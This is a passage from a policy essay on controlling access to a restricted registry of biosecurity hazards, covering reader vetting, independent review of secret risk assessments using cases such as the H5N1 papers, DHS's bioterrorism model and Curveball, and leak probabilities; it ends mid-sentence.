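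It is hard to write a decoy that looks real to an intruder but does not mislead an honest reader. A reader browsing the compartment might open it out of curiosity, or waste months working on a defence against it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest putting subtle biological impossibilities in decoy datasets, such as a protein that could not fold. This works for data about existing organisms because experts can confirm that the feature is impossible. They often can't do this for future technologies, and someone inventing a convincing fake hazard might accidentally describe a real one. An idea that researchers have already tested and found not to work would make a safer decoy.

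## Vetting readers and granting access

The invented registry has 150 readers, each admitted individually. Its custodian has to decide who may apply, what applicants must prove, who reviews them, what they sign, how long their access lasts and how they can appeal against a refusal. In early 2012, officials and scientists tried to settle all these questions within a few months for two papers on H5N1 bird flu, but gave up.

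### The bird flu papers

These were Fouchier's paper, from Rotterdam, and a similar one from a group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo. In December 2011 the US government, on the advice of its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details, which would go separately to scientists and health officials with a need to know. The journals were willing to consider this if the government could create a channel for sharing the details.

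The channel for giving vetted readers access was never set up. At the end of March 2012 the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The missing channel was only part of the reason, because the board had also seen revised papers and new information about risks and benefits. The journals had published both papers in full by the end of June.

Export control was one obstacle. US rules exempt research intended for publication, but scientists who voluntarily accept limits on publication could lose the exemption, as the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains. Sending the details to one laboratory in Vietnam might then have required a licence, even though publishing them worldwide would not. The rules also don't cover exchanges between American citizens inside the United States, so they would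 have screened readers by nationality rather than need. Fouchier also had to get a licence under Dutch export rules before his paper could appear.

Freedom-of-information law was another obstacle. Anyone can request records from a US agency, and the agency needs a legal ground to refuse. Because the results were unclassified, an agency that kept the details to share with a few people might have had to release them to anyone who asked.

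The laboratories with the strongest claim to the details were in countries where bird flu was killing people and poultry, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. American officials would have had difficulty vetting these laboratories or enforcing confidentiality there. Indonesia had already stopped sharing virus samples in 2007, complaining that it got too little in return, and an American-controlled channel for sharing the details would probably have revived that dispute. Experts whom the World Health Organization gathered in Geneva in February 2012 concluded that nobody could build a workable channel quickly, and preferred full publication after a delay.

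Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, later told a committee of the National Academies why he thought sharing on a need-to-know basis was infeasible. He asked who would hold the data, who would decide which people could see them and by what criteria, and how the information could stay confidential once it reached a university or a public health laboratory. In 2012 *Nature* adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or distributing them only to selected readers.

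### A scheme that a journal accepted

In October 2025 *Science* published a study under terms that answer at least three of Campbell's questions. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues had found a gap in how DNA orders are screened and helped fix it. They published the findings but entrusted the hazardous data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

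Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers apply to IBBIS for access. They give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert biosecurity committee reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software, so someone who only wants to check a result doesn't need to receive the program that produced it. Before receiving any material, approved applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to what they will see and forbids them to disclose it.

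That promise is Microsoft's only answer to Campbell's question about confidentiality, and it is weak. The custodian can sue for breach of contract after a leak but can't get the data back, and a court in another country may be slow to enforce the contract. A trusted research environment would at least keep the files on the custodian's computers.

The scheme also plans for the distant future, which the bird flu proposal never got as far as doing. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, but Microsoft gives no test for deciding when it has. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organisation will take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely, modelled on one that supports a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. An endowment frees the custodian from annual appeals to a funder who may lose interest, but it is expensive. If a fund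 can safely spend 4% of its value a year, it needs $2.5 million for every $100,000 of annual costs. A registry with ten staff costing $100,000 each would need $25 million.

This worked where the bird flu channel did not for three reasons. First, IBBIS is a private body outside the United States, so its files are not the records of a US agency. Second, Microsoft and its partners started the project in late 2023 and had time to work out the terms before publication. Third, and probably most important, the people who most needed the details already had them. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from DNA suppliers and screening-software firms, who could repair their systems without applying for access. The scheme mainly has to serve later researchers who want to check or extend the work. With bird flu, many of the people who needed the details were strangers in other countries,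 and a registry would have many such readers too.

The same list includes Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS. A researcher who doubts the study must therefore request its data from one of the organisations that produced it. There is no sign that IBBIS has abused this position, and a custodian that understands the material can judge requests better. But a registry should send requests from critics to reviewers who had no part in writing the entry.

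Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published how many people have applied, how many the committee approved or how long it took. Horvitz used the same arrangement for the hazardous data from the July 2026 follow-up study. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed small international organisation whose material closely matches that of the Microsoft study. It had already spent staff time on its access scheme, and expected to spend more on checking each user and to pay lawyers to handle the agreements and export control. Money was a key difficulty, and the organisation had no standard agreements to copy.

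Researchers may also hesitate to deposit their work because it could count for less towards promotion. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, reports that *Science* accepted a study with restricted data, but that these committees reward open code and open models. Most committees would not count a restricted release as a comparable achievement, according to the post. This is one person's experience, but the incentive is plausible, and a registry would have to offer contributors some other form of credit.

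### What an applicant has to prove

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose borrowing "know your customer" checks from anti-money-laundering rules. Software cannot reliably predict what a new biological design will do, so blocking requests by their content will miss some dangerous ones. The case for checking people is even simpler in a registry, because nearly every closed field is dangerous and only the requester varies.

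The most detailed set of checks is in Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. The framework covers AI tools for biology, such as models that predict how a virus will behave, and sorts them into four levels of risk. What a user must show depends on the level, and on whether the user wants to download the whole model or only send it questions on a computer that the developer controls:

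| Risk of the tool | To download the model | To use it on the developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Nothing | Nothing |
| Low | Identity and a relevant affiliation | Nothing |
| Medium | Also a reason to use it | Identity and a relevant affiliation |
| High | Also a specific project that needs it | Also a reason to use it |

Carter and Butchello suggest ways to check each of these, which they describe as guidance and not as fixed rules:

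- **Identity and affiliation:** an automatic check of an email address or phone number, and evidence of belonging to a relevant institution or group.
- **A reason:** a phone or video call or an official identity document, plus some sign of scientific work, such as publications or conference talks. Applicants would also complete safety training if a suitable course exists.
- **A specific project:** funding documents, proof that an institution supports or oversees the project, or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans.

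DNA suppliers already ask for more than this when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin. They often want documents proving that the institution is genuine and approval signed by its biosafety officer. Access to a registry's mechanism fields should require at least as much, since many will describe something more dangerous than an ordinary listed toxin.

The table's last column is the most useful for a registry. People who use a tool on the developer's computer face the checks for one level lower, because the developer can watch what they do and refuse a request. A registry's custodian could likewise apply lighter checks to people who only ask questions than to people who read the entries. A minister's aide who wants to know how many hazards a better respirator would stop could get the number with proof of identity and a reason, while a vaccine designer who has to read the mechanism would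 need a documented project.

The framework is still a proposal. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that most users of powerful biological AI models, honest or not, face no safeguards. In February 2026, NTI's Yassif wrote that it would next define the risk levels more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the method.

Some custodians check the institution and leave it to answer for its staff. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. Institutions must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which reviews their safety and security controls before admitting them. This is quicker than checking every scientist, and the institution has a reputation to lose. But it shuts out anybody who works alone or for a small organisation that OpenAI has not selected.

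### Refusals and appeals

Most checks of legitimacy favor people at established, well-funded institutions, as Carter and Butchello acknowledge. Some access rules also require seniority. To use dbGaP, a US government database of genetic and health data, lead researchers from outside the government are generally expected to have a tenure-track post or its equivalent. A junior field scientist who was the first to see an outbreak would not qualify.

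Informal sharing may be no fairer. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) describes two experiments in which researchers sent scientists more than 29,000 emails asking for papers or data. Access depended partly on the apparent race and institution of the person asking. The paper also found that scientists in the Global South were 26% less likely than those in the Global North to cite papers with restricted data, and 8% less likely to cite papers behind a paywall. Other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to publish the access criteria and have reviewers record the reason for each refusal.

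Governments may also exclude whole countries. In December 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed restricting access to human genetic data and brain scans for people in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy*. Such a rule is easy to apply and may be right for some entries, since a hostile government can pressure its scientists. But it would keep an entry on an engineered crop disease from breeders in China, which grows more wheat than any other country.

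It is hard to vet readers both fairly and safely. Suppose, for illustration, that 170 people apply to the registry, 3 of them mean harm, and a reviewer judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time. The reviewer will admit about 150 honest people and refuse about 17, so most of the people refused will be honest. There is still a 27% chance (1 − 0.9^3) that at least one of the 3 gets in. If each applicant also needs approval from a second, equally accurate reviewer, that chance falls to 3%, but about 32 honest people will be refused.

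Appeals have the opposite effect. If everyone the first reviewer refused can ask an equally accurate panel to decide again, only about 2 honest people stay out, but the chance of admitting somebody dangerous rises from 27% to 47%, because dishonest applicants also get a second try. It would be safer to hear appeals only on new evidence, such as information from a colleague the first reviewer never reached, or to give successful appellants a lower tier of access first. An independent body should hear appeals, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for disputes about data levels. Microsoft doesn't mention an appeals process in its account of the IBBIS scheme.

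The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. A qualified scientist with good references, a real grant and bad intentions would probably satisfy both reviewers, and neither could foresee that an honest reader would become disloyal years later.

### Time limits and delays

A reader's need ends when the task does, so access should expire. *Implementing CADR Requirements for NIH Websites*, a company press release in the Manchester Times, describes software that automatically cuts off access after 12 months, built for NIH-funded repositories that control access to research data. The registry could do the same. Renewing 150 readers once a year means about three renewals a week, and staff can use each one to ask what the reader has done with the entries. Someone who hasn't used them for a year probably doesn't need them, and dropping that person reduces the number of people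 who could leak them. Former readers can still remember what they read, so their promise of confidentiality has to outlast their access.

Renewals also add to a workload that small custodians already struggle with. PhysioNet, a repository of medical data, asks applicants for a training report, a reference and preferably an institutional email address. Its notice *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned that staffing changes in the research group that runs it were likely to delay applications significantly. A delay of a few months that would annoy a medical statistician could have the same effect as a refusal for a vaccine developer in the first weeks of an epidemic. A registry therefore needs trained substitutes for its reviewers. It could also vet people before an emergency and give them access only when one occurs.

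### Reading rooms open to anyone

The United States restricts access to worst-case scenarios for chemical accidents with almost no vetting of readers. A 1990 law required plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals to describe the worst accident they could have, including how many people live within its reach. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these scenarios on the internet. The FBI and others warned that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose a target, and in 1999 Congress restricted access to the scenarios.

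Under rules issued in 2000, anyone can go to one of at least 50 federal reading rooms, show official photo identification, sign in and read the scenarios on paper, and no official asks why. Visitors may take notes but may not copy or remove the documents. Each month they can read the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, plus any plant whose worst accident could reach the area where they live or work. The rules also provided for a service that tells people whether an address might be within reach of such an accident, without giving them the scenario.

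The monthly limit protects the list as a whole much better than it protects any one entry. About 12,000 plants now file accident plans, so one visitor reading ten a month would need about 100 years to read them all. People can find out about a plant near their home, but they can't easily rank every plant in the country by the number of people it could kill. The protection is much weaker against an organised group, whose members could share the work. The 1999 law penalises officials and certain researchers who disclose the scenarios, but not ordinary visitors who repeat what they read.

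This would be a terrible way to control access to a registry's mechanism fields, because a visitor could read ten workable methods of mass killing in the first month, and even one is too many. It suits the open fields better. Bostrom's point about attackers applies to a complete index of 200 hazards with the expected damage for each, even if every line is harmless on its own. A custodian could let farmers, doctors and local officials look up the hazards that concern them without giving anyone the full index.

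### Who is excluded and what the custodian records

| Scheme | Who is excluded | What the custodian records |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu channel, never built | People without a need to know, and perhaps foreigners without an export licence | Never settled |
| IBBIS | People without a relevant affiliation and research purpose | Identity, affiliation, intended use and a signed agreement |
| NTI framework, highest risk | People who cannot document a project that needs the tool | Proof of identity and project, plus use of the tool if the developer hosts it |
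| Chemical reading rooms | People without photo identification or far from a reading room | Names of visitors, who confirm that they are within the monthly limit |

The reading rooms exclude the fewest people and collect the least information about their readers. That seems right for residents, who should not have to justify wanting to know about a risk that somebody else has imposed on them. IBBIS and NTI ask for a purpose because their material is more dangerous and fewer people have a use for it. The custodian can also compare later requests with the stated purpose. If a reader who applied to work on wheat starts requesting entries on cyberweapons, a reviewer can ask why.

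These records are hazardous too. A spy who obtained a file showing which 15 people can read about a particular weapon would know whom to bribe or threaten. The file could also harm the readers' careers. One person told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. The custodian could reduce the danger by logging what readers open under code numbers, storing their names separately, and requiring two officials to agree before anyone matches names to numbers. Investigators could still trace a leak, but a thief who stole only the log would not know whose reading it described.

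## Checking an assessment when few may read it

The people a custodian admits to a compartment have to find its mistakes as well as keep its secrets. In the invented registry, only 15 people can notice if an entry overstates a hazard, recommends a useless defence or relies on an unstated assumption.

### How many readers it takes to find an error

Suppose each reader has an independent 5% chance of catching a given error. The chance that at least one of n readers catches it is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 54% for the 15 readers of a compartment and 99.95% for the 150 readers of an undivided registry. If each of the 200 entries had one serious error, about 93 would go uncaught in the compartments, and probably none would in the undivided registry.

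Even 54% is an overestimate, because authors are bad at spotting their own mistakes. If five of the 15 readers wrote the entry, the other ten have only a 40% chance of catching the error. Readers also tend to share training and assumptions, and the table shows two simple versions of this problem. In one, 30% of errors follow from something every reader believes, so nobody catches them. In the other, readers come in groups of five with the same training, and everyone in a group notices exactly the same errors, so 15 readers catch only as many as three independent readers would.

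| Readers | All independent | 30% of errors invisible to everyone | Groups of five think alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 54% | 38% | 14% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 70% | 79% |

If all the readers share a blind spot, a custodian will never get above 70% by adding more like them. Adding a few people with different training would do more good.

Compartments also hide facts that would expose an error. For about 90% of the pairs of entries, no reader can see both, so a mistake in one entry may survive even if the other contradicts it.

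Finally, a reader can judge whether an assessment's argument is consistent, but somebody has to repeat a measurement to find out whether it was right.

### A toxin that other laboratories could not test

A botulinum toxin reported in 2013, which seemed to resist existing antitoxins, is a good example. Stephen Arnon and colleagues at California's health department had found, in a sick baby, the bacterium that made it, and they named the toxin type H. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them withhold the gene sequence. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier case of a life-science journal redacting a paper for security reasons.

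The sequence was withheld, and the bacterium itself was also hard to get. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterium in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. At a meeting in May 2012, officials from health and defence agencies also asked for it so that they could test the government's stockpiled antitoxins. A German researcher who repeatedly asked for the sequence said that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum. The researcher thought that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories recognise the toxin in patients.

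Within a year of getting the bacterium, the CDC found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked, according to NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues confirmed the result with purified toxin in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA from a Genetically Modified Clostridium botulinum Strain* (2016). Nobody seems sure why the first test went wrong. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told the news service CIDRAP that the California team may have used a weaker, older antitoxin, but she called this a guess.

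Secrecy delayed the correction, although it did not cause the faulty test. The plan for ending the secrecy made the delay worse. Helen Branswell, a health reporter, wrote that the journal would add the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin. One already existed, but the people best placed to find that out did not have the bacterium.

Secrecy also made it easy to believe that someone independent had checked the work. An editorial in the journal reported that a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. Korch (2014), responding for the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote that officials had never seen the manuscripts and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

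The parts that Arnon did publish were still useful. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, questioned whether the team had checked that its antitoxins worked. He also noted that a combination of existing antitoxins had protected the mice, which suggested a hybrid. He was largely right, but could not prove it without the bacterium or the sequence.

Paul Keim, a former chair of the US biosecurity advisory board, thought the journal had been right to redact the papers, but argued that other laboratories could have received the sequence in confidence, through a neutral third party or with a date for its release. This seems right, and the third party matters most, because a scientist who controls access to the evidence also controls who can prove the claim wrong, even if he is sincere about the danger, as Arnon may have been. Before accepting an entry, a registry's custodian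 should make authors hand over whatever another laboratory needs to repeat the work.

### A wrong formula in a secret model

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths from attacks. The assessment was originally secret. At the department's request, a panel from the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the method. The panel's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), lists problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to models far more detailed than the data could support.

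The assessment divided an attack into 17 stages, from the choice of target to the government's response. Experts, mostly from the contractor that built the model, estimated the probability of each option at each stage. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path, then multiplied the result by the number of deaths.

The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains an error in how the model handled repeated attacks. Suppose that after one successful attack, each further attempt succeeds with probability λ, and the first failure ends the series. The expected number of successful attacks is 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9.

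The model instead used 1 + λ / (1 + λ)², which gives about 1.25, roughly an eighth of the correct value. Panel members noticed the mistake on a visit to the contractor, because the formula still gave 1.25 when λ was 1 and the attacks should never have ended. The contractor later offered 1 + λ / (1 − λ)², which gives 91, about nine times the correct value. The panel chose λ = 0.9 as an illustration, so the effect on the real results could have been much smaller.

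A good mathematics student could have caught this error, and the formula contained no information about any pathogen. Classifying the formula with the rest kept it from nearly everyone who might have corrected it.

The second problem was that DHS divided all its results by an undisclosed constant to make the risks of the 28 agents add up to 1. Three agents with 600, 300 and 100 expected deaths would appear as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as would three agents with 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000. If better detectors cut the deaths from every agent by two thirds, no figure in the assessment would change. The panel could not reproduce any of the results. Withholding the constant did not protect a secret, because the scaled results had to stay classified anyway.

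The panel's most basic objection was that the model gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as though they were earthquakes, when terrorists watch a country's defences and adapt. This objection had less to do with secrecy, since risk analysts have the same argument about public models. DHS (2008) replied that its experts' estimates already allowed for adaptation. It also doubted that terrorists could work out which choices would kill the most people, and cited outside specialists who disagreed with the panel about the method.

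DHS admitted only one mathematical error and said it did not affect the results. It also said that a simpler analysis it ran in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. That is some reassurance, but outsiders could not see the numbers behind either claim.

### A hundred reports from one man

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described factories on trucks. German intelligence officers questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. US military intelligence circulated about 100 of his reports without checking whether he was honest, because its officers thought that was the analysts' job.

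After the invasion, investigators found no such factories. Curveball had claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq when it supposedly happened. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, concluded that he had made it all up, and withdrew his reports that May.

A presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that secrecy about sources had made the evidence look broader than it was. The 2002 estimate cited several sources, but all but one had supplied only one report each. Military intelligence had already declared one of these single-report sources a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts went on using it. Analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several. If each source has a 30% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question and three independent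 sources agree, the chance that they are wrong is only about 7% (0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.7³)). If all three reports come from the same person, it may still be 30%.

Secrecy also separated a warning about Curveball from the knowledge of how little other evidence there was. In the autumn of 2002, a German contact warned a senior CIA operations officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. The officer thought this mattered little because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence, but the analysts knew how little else they had. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that German officials later said they had warned the Americans that he had never claimed to make germ weapons and had never seen anyone else make them.

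But better sharing would not have been enough. The CIA's main analysts on Iraqi biological weapons knew about many of the doubts, and one of them argued about Curveball face to face with a sceptical colleague that December. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that his trucks supposedly took, analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. The commission blamed the failure mainly on what analysts already believed about Iraq. Secrecy did the most damage higher up. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's story in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003 without having heard that CIA officers doubted it.

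The mistake also spread to assessments of chemical weapons. Some analysts had begun to think that Iraq had few of them, but Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country that hid one kind of weapon would probably hide another. The agencies had no reliable way to trace which later assessments depended on a discredited source. The custodian of a registry could record the sources of every entry under code numbers. If a source proved false, a program could then list the affected entries in all ten compartments without identifying the source.

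### The wrong pandemic

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and, since 2008, has published a shorter version called the National Risk Register. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the 2019 assessment's two main scenarios for infectious disease were an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and a new disease other than influenza that would kill 200. Covid-19, a disease of the second kind, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

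Officials had based the smaller figure on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Their scientific advisers had said a similar outbreak was likely but that they could not estimate anything beyond it. The health department still used SARS as its only model, and so assumed that a new disease would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on extreme risks complained that the assessment process was too secretive. It recommended that the government publish the assessment by default and withhold only what would endanger national security. Some of the Inquiry's findings support this. No outsider had reviewed the assessment until 2021, when officials commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to do so. Editions from 2008 to 2019 also repeated the claim that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received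 one, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Any outside reviewer could have found the problem by asking to see the plan.

However, the central mistake was visible in the public register, which had featured influenza prominently for years. The 2017 edition estimated that a new infectious disease could kill up to 100 people. Any scientist could have objected, but few did, because experts throughout the West also considered influenza the greatest threat. This looks like one of those errors that nearly everyone misses, so publishing the classified version might not have exposed it.

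One outsider, Deirdre Hine, did see part of the problem when she reviewed the response to swine flu in 2010. She warned that people could mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. The government had ten years to act on her warning, but Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessment, told the Inquiry that the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. Finding more errors helps little if the office responsible cannot correct the ones it already knows about.

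The UK also had less independent checking than it appeared to. Scotland published its own risk assessment in 2018, but it was mostly the UK version with Scottish population figures. Wales relied on the UK assessment and Northern Ireland followed the same approach, so all four governments overlooked much the same things.

### Outside panels with clearances

A custodian can admit a few outsiders to check the work without opening the registry to everyone. Suppose three visiting specialists each have a 20% chance of catching an error. If they join the 15 ordinary readers, the chance that somebody catches it rises from 54% to 76%. The custodian would need 13 more ordinary readers to get the same improvement, and each of them could leak the registry's contents.

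The bioterrorism panel is the best evidence for this remedy. Its members tried simple cases, which outsiders are good at, and found a wrong formula that the contractor had missed. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) wanted DHS to set up a standing panel of senior specialists to guide and review later editions.

The case is also a warning about how an agency can frustrate its reviewers. The panel wrote a fairly favorable interim report in early 2007 and a far harsher final one. It explained the change by saying that it had received the full assessment only after the interim report. DHS disputed this, because it had sent copies to the chair and another important member the previous October. Either way, most members seem to have given their first opinion without reading the full assessment.

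DHS received the final draft in January 2008 for a security check. Under the department's procedure, the people who had produced the technical content checked the draft first, so they read the panel's criticism months before the public did, and they wrote a rebuttal. DHS did not expect the report to come out until late September. A registry should give the security check to someone who had no part in the entry, set a deadline, and let that person remove only hazardous details.

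JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, shows how a standing panel can check a secret assessment. Many of its members have security clearances and spend part of each summer on technical questions that may be secret. In 2006, they reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium in nuclear warheads would last. They agreed that in most warhead types it would last at least 100 years, and the government released a short summary. The public learned the conclusion without the design details, but had to trust the panel.

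An agency can also stop paying for advice. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON, and JASON survived because the nuclear weapons agency took over the contract. A registry's panel would be safer with an endowment like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS.

### Two teams working apart

If two teams check the same file separately, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team caught 6 of the first team's 12, so its 10 errors are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the teams found 16, so both missed about 4.

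The estimate depends on the teams being independent. If both notice the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, their findings will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. They had 27 programmers write the same program independently, then ran each version a million times. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Teams therefore need different training as well as separate rooms. They should preferably have different sources too, because any number of separate teams would have been wrong about Iraq if they had all relied on Curveball.

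The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows that teams with different expertise can do better. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes were better suited to rockets. Their dissent appeared in the 2002 estimate but did not change its conclusion. A registry should likewise keep a minority view in the entry, where a minister will see it, instead of making the teams agree on one version.

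### Red teams

A red team's job is to attack a plan or an assessment. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* describes the Inquiry's version as a group of experts from outside government who would challenge the evidence, policies and advice behind emergency plans. They would ask, for example, what would happen if the next pandemic was not influenza.

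A red team would address the British failure better than extra readers would, because it would have to question what everyone believes. But there is little evidence that red teams make assessments more accurate. The best-known trial was in 1976, when the CIA let outside critics, called Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet military strength from the same secret files. Most of Team B's members had been chosen for their hard-line views, and several of their alarming conclusions turned out to be wrong. The commission on Iraq still favored contrarian groups, but it wanted them to argue for smaller threats as well as larger ones, and considered them an incomplete solution at best.

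The people on a red team should probably believe what they argue. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups came up with more original ideas when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. But people who think most of a registry's hazards are exaggerated are unlikely to apply to read it, so the custodian would have to seek them out.

An organisation can also overrule a red team. In a large American war game in 2002, the general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet with small boats and missiles. The organisers put the ships back into the game and restricted what the general could do next. Overruling a red team would be harder if the custodian had to answer each objection in writing and the outside auditors could read both the objections and the answers.

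### Publishing the method but not the inputs

A custodian can often publish the equations, definitions and software while keeping the contents closed. With the equations public, anybody could have found the error in the repeat-attack formula. Outside researchers who reviewed SecureDNA found a real weakness by reading source code, without needing to see the list of hazards. Officials lost some of this scrutiny when they halted CAISI's public reports on AI models in 2026.

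The registry's custodian could also publish an invented entry and the answer the method gives for it. Outsiders would run the calculation themselves and complain if their answer differed. They would quickly find out if the answer depended on an undisclosed constant.

Publishing the method would have helped much less in the other three cases, where the problems were a faulty test, a dishonest source and a badly chosen scenario, because studying a formula doesn't reveal whether its inputs are false. Some methods are also hazardous to publish, because a detailed procedure for ranking attacks could help an attacker rank them. The custodian could publish the arithmetic but withhold the list of factors that make a hazard more practical.

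### Planting errors on purpose

Unlike these remedies, planting known errors lets a custodian estimate how well the readers are doing. Suppose the custodian puts 20 errors into a review copy and the readers find 8 of them, along with 12 real ones. The readers seem to catch about 40% of errors, so there were probably about 30 real ones, of which 18 remain. With so few planted errors, the detection rate could easily be anything from 20% to 60%, which would leave between 8 and 48 real errors. This estimate is imprecise, but most custodians have none.

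Journals have tested ordinary peer review this way. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several papers and sent the papers to about 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average, and training barely helped. This is much better than the 5% in the invented example, but a competent reviewer should recognise the planted errors, and the mistakes that matter most in a registry may be subtler.

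Planting errors in a file about mass harm is risky, so the custodian should use a separate copy, tell readers that it contains deliberate mistakes, and remove them all before anyone relies on the entry. The errors must not make a hazard look safe to handle or describe a better way to cause harm. They could be wrong sums, missing sources or conclusions that do not follow from the evidence.

The custodian's staff are the wrong people to write the errors planted to test readers. They can plant only errors they can imagine, and readers with the same training will find those relatively easily. An outsider could plant errors that the staff would also miss, for instance by replacing a range of scenarios with a single plausible one and seeing whether any reader asks about the missing scenarios.

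## Estimating and limiting leaks

Hazardous entries can escape from a registry in four ways. Outsiders can break into its computers and steal files. Honest readers can release entries by accident, for example by emailing the wrong attachment. A reader can deliberately leak an entry to a newspaper or a foreign government. An insider can use an entry to hurt people without telling anyone, and the custodian may learn of it only from the attack.

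Compartments give little protection against a thief who breaks into a server that stores all ten, but a great deal against leaks by readers.

### Leaks with 15 and 150 readers

If each reader has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking something, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak from n readers in t years is 1 − 0.999^(n × t). Over ten years, that is 78% for all 150 readers of the invented registry and 14% for the 15 readers of one compartment.

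Dividing the registry into compartments would limit each leak to at most 20 entries instead of 200, and would reduce the chance that any particular entry leaks within ten years from 78% to 14%. The chance of at least one leak would remain 78%, because the same 150 people would still have something to leak. They would still leak 1.5 times in ten years on average.

Fewer readers also catch fewer mistakes. This table uses the earlier assumption that each reader has a 5% chance of noticing a given error:

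| Readers of an entry | Chance that it leaks within ten years | Chance that somebody catches an error in it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14% | 54% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 150 | 78% | 99.95% |

Increasing the number of readers from 15 to 30 raises the chance of catching the error by 25 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 12. Increasing it from 50 to 150 raises the chance of catching the error by only 8 points and the chance of a leak by nearly 40. If a leak and an uncaught error were equally bad, a few dozen readers would be about right. For a workable method of mass killing, a leak is much worse than an uncaught error, so even 15 readers may be too many.

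These figures assume that the same people stay for ten years. If a compartment replaced three of its 15 readers every year, 42 people would have read its entries by the end. If former readers leaked as often as current ones, the chance of a leak would rise from 14% to 25%. Renewing a good reader's term can therefore be safer than appointing a new reader.

### How long secrets last

The 0.1% is invented. The best-known attempt to estimate a real rate is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to know whether the huge conspiracies that some people believe in, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed secret. His formula for a group of constant size is:

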